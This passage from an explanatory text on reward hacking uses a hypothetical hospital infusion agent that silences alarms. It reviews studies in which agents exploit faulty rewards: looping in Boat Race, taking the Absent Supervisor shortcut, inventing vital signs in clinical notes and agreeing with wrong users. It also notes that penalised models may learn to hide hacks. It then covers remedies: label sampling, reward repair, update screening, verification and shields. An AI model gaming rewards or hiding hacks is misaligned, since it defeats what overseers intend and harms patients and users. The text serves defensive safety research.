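If the hospital trains one agent, freezes it and tests it thoroughly, it needs to know only how that agent behaves. Variation between training runs matters when the developers retrain, or when they use early runs to estimate how much training a later one will need. It also matters if they train ten agents and keep the one with the fewest hacks, because some of that agent's good record will be luck. They should test the chosen agent again on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

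### What suppression experiments have found

Further training on a faulty reward does not suppress a hack. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The agent moves around a grid and receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the experimenters wanted. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before this training, all the models did badly on both measures.

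In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. Completing laps earns a hidden score of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to find the nearest reward at once, so they settled on it and never sampled a full lap. But another of their results suggests exploration was only part of the problem. A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Δ is close to zero here, so even an agent that had found the laps would have had little reason to prefer them.

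In the Absent Supervisor environment, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it as a violation. The models learned to take the shortcut. With 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25, though the runs had not fully converged.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several standard remedies:

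- A training method that assigns credit to single steps made no difference.
- Prompts that told the model to explore delayed the hack but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two did not help.
- A small entropy bonus had no effect on the hacks, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

This is expected, because these remedies help an agent find the behaviour that earns the most reward, and in Absent Supervisor that behaviour is the hack.

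A correct reward is not always enough either. In Island Navigation, where the visible reward and the hidden score are the same, models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. The agent loses a point with each step, so ending the episode early scored better than wandering about without finding the goal. In one of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead. Three runs are too few to estimate how often that would happen, since one success in three is compatible with any true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent.

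Training aimed directly at the behaviour has had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. For reward hacking, the agents tried 44 methods on Qwen3.5-2B, and the best closed 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to a model twice the size.

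The agents could build training data for these methods, so they did not have to wait for a hack to turn up by chance. The amount of data seems to have mattered less than its content. In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap across all ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after its full alignment training. Larger training sets did not produce better scores.

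However, closing 96 per cent of the gap falls far short of the hospital's target. A model that had hacked in half of its answers would still hack in 2 per cent of them. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, and even a perfect result on 200 examples supports an upper bound of only 1.5 per cent, which is 150,000 times the target. The 96 per cent figure is also the best of 44 noisy scores, so it probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning, and they list rare failures as a problem their approach does not yet address.

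The training may also have damaged other abilities. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points. The study's check for lost ability did not flag this drop because it used too few problems to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An infusion agent that calculated doses less accurately after safety training might well be more dangerous than before.

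Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide them, as Deng and colleagues warn.

### Estimating the episodes needed

The developers of the infusion agent can make a rough estimate from a short pilot run:

1. **Measure the starting rate.** In 10,000 simulated infusions, the agent silences an untreated alarm in 300, or 3 per cent.
2. **Check that the target is reachable.** Under the corrected reward, the developers measure how much less the hack earns than honest work. If βΔ is below 12.6, no amount of training will bring the rate to 10⁻⁷, and they have to change the penalty or the reward first.
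3. **Train briefly and measure again.** After 20,000 training episodes, the agent silences 30 untreated alarms in 10,000 test infusions. If suppression follows the slow curve, 1/p has risen from 33 to 333, and reaching 10⁻⁷ will take about 670 million episodes. If it is exponential, about 110,000 will do.
4. **Find out which curve applies.** After another 20,000 training episodes, the slow curve predicts about 16 silenced alarms in 10,000 test infusions and the exponential one about 3. A test of that size can usually tell them apart.
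5. **Compare the estimate with the sampling limit.** In 110,000 episodes, a hack rarer than about 10⁻⁵ will hardly appear. The last hundredfold reduction would then rest on generalisation, unless the developers make the dangerous situations more common in training.
6. **Repeat the pilot.** The developers should run it several times and plan for the slowest run, not the average.

The plan's practicality depends on which of the two curves suppression follows. At one second per action, 10,000 parallel copies would finish 110,000 episodes in three hours, but 670 million would take them about two years. The pilot results can also be misleading, because suppression may look exponential while the hack is common and slow down once it is rare. The developers should therefore repeat the measurement as training continues, using larger tests as the hack becomes rarer.

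Each additional training episode also gives the agent another chance to discover a different hack. If the corrected reward still has a flaw that the agent exploits once in a million episodes, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in 110,000 episodes and is practically certain to find it in 670 million. The developers should therefore watch for any unexplained rise in reward during training. They still have to run the full failure-free test on the finished agent, because the curve only predicts its failure rate.

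## How many checked outputs it takes to repair a faulty reward

More training cannot remove a hack that still earns a high reward, so the developers have to correct the reward first. In the hospital example, clinicians would judge whether the infusion agent acted correctly. Their time is expensive, so the developers need to know how many episodes the clinicians must check, and which ones.

### How accurate a reward has to be

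Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a reward is safe to optimise. They compare the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

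Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

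That robot has only eight policies. A learned agent chooses actions with probabilities that training can shift by any small amount, which makes unhackability much harder to achieve. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set (a region where every probability can vary slightly in either direction), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The only useful unhackable proxy is therefore one equivalent to the true reward.

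A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest as those frequencies change. If the directions for two rewards differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

Suppose the true reward for the infusion agent is +1 for each alarm treated and −10 for each untreated alarm silenced. The developers replace the alarm counter with a corrected reward that gives +1 for each alarm treated but only −5 for each untreated alarm silenced. Out of 100 alarms, one policy treats 90 and silences 10, and another treats 30 and leaves 70 to the nurses. The corrected reward gives the first policy 40 and the second 30, but their true scores are −10 and 30. The corrected reward is therefore hackable, because it ranks the two policies in the wrong order even though it penalises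 silencing untreated alarms.

It may still be good enough, because the best policy under both rewards treats all 100 alarms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition is too restrictive if only an equivalent reward can satisfy it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every apparent improvement is real, but a particular training run may still end well.

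The result is milder when the hospital picks from a finite list of policies, such as ten frozen agents. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition their proof needs, that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. But the hospital cannot use the theorem to determine whether its own proxy is unhackable.

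Fluri and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward with low average error on the training data can still lead to high regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the trained agent achieves.

The gap arises because training changes which outputs are common. Suppose a reward is correct on 99 per cent of outputs but gives +1 to the other 1 per cent, whose true value is −1. The mean squared error is only 0.04. If the correctly scored outputs all get 0 and training uses the KL penalty described earlier with β = 10, the odds of an overrated output grow by a factor of e¹⁰. Overrated outputs then make up 99.6 per cent of what the trained model produces.

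### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to spend a small number of expert labels on this problem. Their starting point is a judge, a cheap scoring program (often a language model) that stands in for the experts. The repair has three steps:

1. **Label.** Choose a source of outputs, draw n of them, and have experts give each its true reward.
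2. **Recalibrate.** Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its scoring rules.
3. **Optimise.** Train the model on the corrected judge.

Developers often have experts label the current model's usual outputs. If the reward overrates a kind of output that occurs once in 10,000, the experts will probably never see it, and the error will remain during training.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

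regret ≤ (β/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on outputs drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any model that training might produce and its probability in that source. If training could raise an output's probability from one in a million to one in two, C is at least 500,000, and the bound is of little use unless V is tiny.

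Their remedy, envelope sampling, makes the worst-case C as small as possible. For each output, they take the highest probability that training could give it under any reward close to the current judge. The envelope is these probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

To choose outputs for experts to check, developers first train a model on the uncorrected judge and let it hack the judge. They then draw outputs from this model and accept each with a higher probability the more rarely the model produces it. The experts therefore see the hacks that training would have led to, before anyone releases a model that uses them.

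### A worked example

One of their theorems (Theorem 6) gives label counts for a simple case. A model produces either a good output or one of K bad ones, which have a total probability of ε and are equally likely. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the judge scores every bad output γ above the good one. Each label corrects the judge on that output only. If training is strong enough to expose the judge's errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

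- labels from the model's usual outputs fail if n ≤ (K/2ε) × ln[K / (8 ln(1/δ))];
- labels from the envelope correct every error if n ≥ 2(K + 1) × ln(K/δ);
- labels from any source fail if n ≤ (K/2) × ln[K / (8 ln(1/δ))].

"Fail" means that at least 4 ln(1/δ) of the bad outputs remain unlabelled, so the judge still overrates them.

For K = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 8 ln(1/δ) is about 24 and ln(100/24) is about 1.43. The first limit is therefore 5,000 × 1.43, or about 7,100 labels. The envelope requires 202 × ln(2,000), or about 1,540 labels.

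The figures 7,100 and 1,540 are not quite comparable, because the first is an insufficient number of checked outputs and the second is a sufficient one. The proof method also gives a sufficient number for the usual outputs, (K/ε) × ln(K/δ), or about 76,000.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Labels that still fail | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual outputs | 7,100 | 76,000 |
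| The envelope | 71 | 1,540 |

With 7,100 labels from the usual outputs, about 49 of the 100 bad outputs would remain unlabelled on average, and the theorem guarantees at least 12 with 95 per cent confidence. If only 12 remain and βγ is 10, they make up at least 96 per cent of the trained model's outputs. At the weakest training the theorem covers, where βγ is about 4.6, this minimum is 11 per cent, well above the original 1 per cent.

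The gap between the two sources grows as 1/ε because only a share ε of the usual outputs are bad. Here, the judge already scores 99 in every 100 of the usual outputs correctly, so expert labels on those outputs don't help to repair the reward. If bad outputs were ten times rarer, 71,000 labels from the usual outputs would not be enough. If training is strong enough, 1,540 labels from the envelope would still be enough, because the envelope gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), however rare it was before.

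If a clinician needs five minutes to check an episode, 1,540 labels take 128 hours and 76,000 take more than 6,000. Catching a known hack takes much less time. The infusion agent silences untreated alarms in 3 per cent of its episodes, so 100 ordinary episodes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The envelope is useful for the rarer hacks that nobody has noticed yet.

The theorem is pessimistic in one respect, since a label usually corrects more than one output. If a clinician marks the silencing of one blocked-line alarm as wrong, the developers can correct the reward for all such alarms. K is then closer to the number of distinct kinds of fault than to the number of bad episodes. However, the theorem assumes that every label is right and every correction works.

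Even fully repairing the reward does not remove the minimum rate of bad outputs set by the KL penalty. In this example, with β = 10, the trained model would still produce a bad output about 4.6 times in ten million, more than four times the hospital's target.

### Tests on clinical notes and trivia

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on a small language model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A second language model, the judge, scored how complete each note was and gave credit for documented vital signs, including invented ones. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed precise numbers for blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen, and the judge gave it full marks.

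A third model rewrote the judge's scoring rules using eight labelled notes, taken either from the original model's usual outputs or from the envelope. Training then ran for up to 128 updates, with three repetitions.

| After 128 updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge corrected with usual outputs | 19.8 per cent | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0 per cent | 0.658 |
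| Model before training | 1.6 per cent | 0.651 |

The scoring rules help explain the difference. Rules written from envelope samples gave no credit for vital signs if the note contained any invented number, while rules written from usual outputs only capped or reduced the score.

The 19.8 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.7 to 42.2 per cent, but the interval for the difference between the two methods excludes zero. Quality hardly rose above the untrained model's, so the envelope helped mainly by preventing damage. The labels and quality scores came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians. Any fault it shared with the judge would have been neither corrected nor counted in the results.

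The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model's error rate was 3.1 per cent before optimisation and 37.7 per cent after optimisation on the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the model's usual answers left the error rate above 33 per cent, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1 per cent.

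Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so there were 116 answers to label. Collecting them all took over 14,000 draws from the model's usual answers but only 450 from the envelope. The ratio is about 31, close to the 1/ε that the theorem predicts for wrong answers with a probability of 3.1 per cent. This test of the theory is clean but easy, because Dandapanthula and colleagues knew whether every answer was right and calculated the effect of training exactly instead of training the model.

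They also tried a simpler source, the hacking model's outputs without reweighting. For the clinical notes after 64 updates, this left 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the usual outputs. On the trivia questions, it came close to the envelope, with an error rate of 4.8 per cent after 256 labels. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore came from showing the labeller what a hacking model does.

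The reweighting matters more when the judge overrates some faults much more than others. In simulations with four such faults, the hacking model concentrated on the most overrated one, so labels from its outputs corrected that fault and left the other three uncorrected. After 64 labels, the regret was still above 3.4, compared with less than 0.2 for the envelope. A developer who doesn't know how many faults there are has reason to include outputs that the hacking model rarely produces.

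### How close the judge must be to the truth

The guarantee for the envelope assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the original judge. Here "close" means that the difference has a typical size of at most M and a range across outputs of at most S. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this assumption typically cannot be verified. Checking it would require the true reward of outputs that nobody has labelled.

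Developers can make the assumption safer with larger limits, but this spreads the envelope over more outputs and weakens the bound. In the clinical experiment, S could be anywhere from 2 to 256, although both scores ran only from 0 to 1. Dandapanthula and colleagues chose S so that the sampler would accept about 80 per cent of its draws, not to estimate the judge's error.

The infusion agent's alarm counter fits this assumption poorly. It gives one point for silencing an untreated alarm on a drug that keeps a patient alive, while the true value might be −1,000 on the same scale. S would have to be at least 1,001 to cover the error that matters most. An S that large would also make sampling harder. In one small simulation with S = 7 and β = 2, the sampler would already have needed about 240,000 draws per accepted output. Dandapanthula and colleagues offer a second method that trains a model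 to produce envelope samples directly, but they have not yet demonstrated it at scale for language models.

### Learning corrections from preferences

Experts often find it easier to say which of two episodes is better than to score each one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to learn a correction g, so that

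repaired reward = original reward + g.

Their method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as an older agent. A person says which episode in each pair is better. The method then fits g to these preferences, retrains the agent and repeats.

Many different corrections g to the original reward could fit the same preferences. If the original reward ranked a pair of episodes wrongly, g could raise the reward of the better episode or lower that of the worse one, and the method favours lowering it for the worse one. Where the original reward ranked a pair as the person did, the method keeps g close to zero. The correction therefore applies mainly to behaviour that the original reward overrates, which is the source of most reward hacks.

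For one version of the method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T. This bound, averaged per round, falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that an episode's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the method sometimes picks its comparisons to reduce uncertainty. Neither assumption holds in their main experiments, so the bound does not cover the version they tested.

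A second guarantee is closer to the tested version. If the repaired reward stops changing the agent from one round to the next, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired and true rewards are then unhackable over just those two policies, a far weaker claim than unhackability over every policy training could produce. The guarantee also requires noise-free preferences over every possible pair of episodes, whereas the experiments sampled noisy preferences.

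The tests covered simulated traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid puzzle. After the first round of preferences, the method was never worse than any alternative. In every task except traffic control, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. However, a program with access to the true reward generated the preferences, so the results don't show how many comparisons clinicians would have to make.

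The insulin task is the closest of the four to the hospital's. Its original reward prioritized the cost of treatment, and the resulting agent sacrificed patients' health to save money. The method repaired the reward, but performance eventually deteriorated when training continued for longer than it had during the repair, so a reward that works for one amount of training may fail with more.

### Screening each update

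Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) leaves the faulty reward in place and is designed to keep harmful experience out of training. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski developed it for agents that learn from a store of past steps, each recording a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation (*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, 2026).

When a new step has a surprising reward, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the step in the store and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value, and keeps the step only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

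The guarantee depends on the evaluator's accuracy. In this method, ε is the largest amount by which the evaluator's score can differ from a copy's true average reward. If MCVL accepts a step, then

true reward with the step ≥ score with it − ε ≥ score without it − ε ≥ true reward without it − 2ε.

A step that MCVL accepts lowers the true reward by at most 2ε, and MCVL never rejects a step that would raise it by more than 2ε. But the bound on losses applies to each step separately, so 1,000 accepted steps could in principle lower the true reward by 2,000ε.

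Like a budget for average cost, the bound can miss rare disasters. Suppose silencing a critical alarm lowers the reward by 1,000 points. A step that raised the frequency of silenced alarms from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ per episode would lower the average reward by only 0.1 points, so the guarantee covers this case only if ε is below 0.05.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in seven environments (four grid puzzles and three simulated robots). In all seven, it ended up performing comparably to an agent trained on the true reward. In one of the puzzles, Absent Supervisor, Çağatan and Zhao's language models had learned to take the shortcut. MCVL avoided it after initial training in a version where the supervisor was always present.

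The evaluator needs that initial training to learn what good behaviour looks like from data without hacks. With no such data, MCVL did no better than ordinary training in the puzzle where Opryshko and colleagues tested this. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, because such movements were unlikely to trigger the hack. For the puzzles, the researchers removed the opportunity to hack from the starting environment, which required knowing what the hack was.

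The screening may also contribute less than the main result suggests. When Opryshko and colleagues removed it and froze the reward estimates learned from the clean data, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In Absent Supervisor, though, removing the screening led to hacking. MCVL also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks.

MCVL would probably miss the infusion agent's hack. Nurses rightly silence alarms set off by loose sensors, so even clean hospital data would train the evaluator to predict a point for silencing an alarm. When the agent later silenced a blocked-line alarm and earned a point, the reward would match that prediction, and MCVL would keep the step without checking it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap. Their example is a boat-racing game in which the agent collects boosts instead of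 following the track, because the evaluator treats the reward for boosts as legitimate.

### When to stop labelling

For the infusion agent, the most promising of these repairs is to let a copy of the agent hack the alarm counter in simulation and have clinicians label its episodes, including some of the rare ones. But the label counts in the worked example depend on K, the number of kinds of fault in the reward, which the hospital doesn't know.

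The rule of three gives a rough way to decide when to stop checking. Suppose the developers decide in advance to have a fresh batch of 300 episodes checked, and the clinicians find no new kind of fault in it. The developers can then be 95 per cent confident that undiscovered faults occur in at most 1 per cent of episodes from that source.

One per cent can still be too much, because correcting the known faults makes the others more common. Suppose 95 per cent of the hacking copy's episodes contain a known fault, 4 per cent are honest and 1 per cent contain an undiscovered fault. If the developers correct the known fault and train again from the same starting point with the same KL penalty, honest episodes still outnumber those with the undiscovered fault by four to one, so that fault now appears in a fifth of all episodes. The clinicians therefore have to label a new batch of episodes from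 the retrained agent after every repair.

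## Proving limits on what the agent can do

Relabelling and retraining make the infusion agent less likely to silence an untreated alarm, but engineers need a proof to rule it out. They can try to prove a property of the trained network, or leave the network as it is and restrict its actions.

A proof about the network covers the agent's own decisions and requires no extra component in the pump, but engineers must analyse all the learned parameters and start again after each retraining. Alternatively, they can restrict the agent by putting a separate component between it and the pump, such as the small program that refuses to silence an alarm until flow resumes. They then prove a property of this component and a model of the pump, and the proof holds whatever the network has learned. This approach requires them to know how the pump and the patient respond to each action, and it may block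 some useful actions.

### Bounding a network's outputs

A verification solver computes limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once, rather than computing the output for one input at a time as a tester does.

Take a toy network with one input, the flow reading x, where 0 means no flow and 1 means the set rate. Engineers want to prove that it never silences an alarm when x is between 0 and 0.2, which indicates a blocked line. The network computes

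a = max(0, 5x), b = max(0, 5x − 0.5), score = a − b − 0.6,

and silences the alarm if the score is above 0. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and many networks consist of layers of weighted sums followed by ReLUs.

The crudest method tracks only the range of each quantity. In this region, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so the score lies between −1.1 and 0.4. Because the upper limit is above 0, the method does not rule out a positive score. The limit is too high because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which no single reading produces together.

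A better method keeps formulas instead of ranges. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so b ≥ 5x − 0.5, and in this region a = 5x. Therefore

score ≤ 5x − (5x − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.1,

and the network never silences the alarm for any of the infinitely many readings in the region.

In larger networks the formulas become less precise with each layer. When the limits are inconclusive, the solver splits the region, or splits a ReLU into its on (positive) and off (zero) cases, and bounds each part. It repeats this until it proves the property for every part or finds an input that violates it. This method is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that the number of parts can grow exponentially, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

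The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed a large table of manoeuvres into 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, avoids checking most of these by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They used it to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

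Solvers now compete each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). A tool receives a network, a region of inputs and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Eleven teams entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared with eight in the previous year's report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas like those above with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The 2026 networks varied greatly in size:

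| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a small drone | 275 | 6 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small Transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Generating camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

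The table lists the networks that the organisers set as problems, and solvers may not be able to prove every property of them. The difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. The image generator is large but has only five inputs, so a solver can divide the input region finely. The properties for VGGNet16 cover changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the Transformer problems and deliberately limited the networks to two or three layers. These networks classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller language model in the SimHack experiments, has about 600 million parameters.

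Solvers can also give wrong answers, partly because many of them analyze the network using exact numbers, while the network itself runs on rounded ones. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only approximately, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the check so that a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly.

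If the infusion agent were a small network that read numbers from sensors, engineers could use such a solver. Suppose the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(score), and the solver proves that silencing always scores at least 16.2 below treating when the readings indicate a blocked line. The probability of silencing is below e^(−16.2), or about 9 × 10⁻⁸. If each infusion had one alarm, the engineers would have met the hospital's target of 10⁻⁷ without running a test episode.

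They could not do this for an agent built on a large language model, because the network is too large and "a blocked line" is hard to describe as a region of possible texts. Even for the small network, the proof covers only one decision at a time. To prove what happens to a patient over many decisions, engineers also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the pump and the patient respond.

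### Computing a shield step by step

A shield blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Engineers compute it from a world model and a safety rule. The rule for alarms is simple because the shield only has to check whether flow has resumed. The rule for doses is harder because doses act with a delay.

In a simplified version of the infusion example, the drug level L in the patient's blood is a whole number and must not exceed 8. At each step the agent orders a dose a of 0 or 1 unit, which enters the blood one step later. The state therefore also includes q, the pending dose from the step before. Meanwhile the body clears c units, where c is 0 or 1. The next level is

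L + q − c,

and a becomes the new pending dose.

A filter that checked only the next level would be unsafe, so the shield has to look further ahead. At L = 8 with nothing pending, ordering a unit leaves the next level at 7 or 8, and both are allowed. But if the body clears nothing for two steps, the level reaches 9, and it is too late to cancel the dose.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, describes the standard method, which treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. Here that means assuming c = 0 whenever this would do harm. Applied to the infusion example, the method has four steps:

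1. **Mark the unsafe states.** These are all states with L of 9 or more.
2. **Mark the states from which the agent cannot prevent harm.** At L = 8 and q = 1, the next level is 9 if the body clears nothing, whatever the agent orders. This state is dangerous although its level is still within the limit.
3. **Repeat until no more states qualify.** In any other state with a safe level, L + q is at most 8. If the agent orders nothing, the sum stays at or below 8, so there are no further dangerous states.
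4. **Allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.** In the worst case the next level is L + q and the pending dose is a, so the shield allows a dose only if L + q + a ≤ 8.

The result near the limit is as follows.

| Level L | Pending dose q | May the agent order 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | No |
| 7 | 1 | No |
| 8 | 1 | The shielded agent never reaches this state |

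The shielded agent can be in 17 states, and the shield restricts its actions in only two of them. The calculation does not use the policy or the reward, so even an agent that had learned that overdoses earned reward could not take the level above 8, provided the patient starts in one of these 17 states and the model is right. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), states the general result that every policy that acts through such a shield is safe.

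An upper limit alone would allow the agent to give no drug at all, which can also kill the patient. If the level must stay between 6 and 8, a shield still exists, but it has to require a unit whenever L + q = 7 and forbid one whenever L + q = 8. No other sums are safe, so the shield determines every dose. If the level must stay between 7 and 8, no shield exists, because either giving a unit or withholding one could take the level out of range. The hospital would have to relax the limits, measure clearance before each dose or find a faster-acting drug.

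A shield enforces safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One example is "the agent never silences an alarm before flow resumes". Another is "a nurse is called within two minutes of every blocked line", because the rule is broken as soon as two minutes pass without a call. "The agent eventually treats every blocked line" is not a safety property, because however long a line has been blocked, the agent might still treat it. To enforce this rule, the shield would have to set a limit on how long the agent could wait.

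### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield treats a rare event in the same way as a common one. Suppose the body fails to clear the drug in only 1 step in 100, independently each time. At L = 8 and q = 0, a dose of one unit followed by none takes the level to 9 only if clearance fails twice in a row. The probability is

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.

A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 10⁻³ therefore allows the dose.

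In general, the shield needs the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from each state. Engineers calculate this by working backwards, with

risk(s) = minimum over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, action) × risk(s′),

where s is the current state, s′ a possible next state, and the risk of an unsafe state is 1. The state with L = 8 and q = 1 has a risk of 0.01, and the other states with a safe level have a risk of 0. An action is allowed if the average risk of the states it leads to is at or below the threshold. Engineers usually limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time even a very rare failure may become certain.

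After the risky dose, the patient has a 1 per cent chance of reaching L = 8 with q = 1. No action in that state meets the threshold, so the engineers must also specify a fallback, which in this case is to order nothing.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk can be far higher than the threshold suggests. If an agent orders a unit whenever the shield allows, it will keep the patient at the edge of the safe region and take a risk of about 10⁻⁴ at nearly every step. Over the 1,000 steps of an infusion, the chance of an overdose is about 9 per cent, although no single order carries a risk above the threshold of 10⁻³. The review has a similar example, in which an agent may take a risky action at every step because it could always have behaved safely afterwards.

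To limit the total, Goodall and colleagues describe shields that give the agent a risk budget for the whole episode. One way is to divide the budget in advance. A budget of 10⁻³ shared equally among 1,000 steps gives each step 10⁻⁶, so the shield would never allow a dose with a risk of 10⁻⁴. It is less wasteful to keep an account:

new budget = lowest risk from the new state + (old budget − risk of the action taken).

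Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 10⁻³ and orders the risky dose at L = 8. If the body clears a unit, as it usually does, the lowest risk from the new state is 0 and the budget falls to 9 × 10⁻⁴. After ten such doses with no failed clearance, the budget is zero and the shield allows only what the absolute shield would. If clearance fails after the first dose, the lowest risk rises to 0.01 and the budget becomes 0.0109, which allows the agent to withhold the next dose but not to order one. The average of the two possible budgets, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the original 10⁻³, which is why the total risk cannot exceed the starting budget.

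A more elaborate version lets the agent decide where to take its allowed risk. In an example from the tutorial, the agent's overall probability of failure must be no more than 50 per cent, and it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a state where risk brings a large reward. If it takes no risk elsewhere, it can accept a failure probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent, in that state. Goodall and colleagues give a theorem that every policy under this kind of shield respects the overall limit, and that the best policy within the limit remains available.

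If the hospital set the same limit of 10⁻⁷ per infusion for overdoses as for silenced alarms, a single dose with a risk of 10⁻⁴ would exceed it. The probabilistic shield would then forbid the same doses as the absolute one. For severe harms, a probabilistic shield gives the agent useful extra freedom only if the individual risks are very small.

### Shields in experiments

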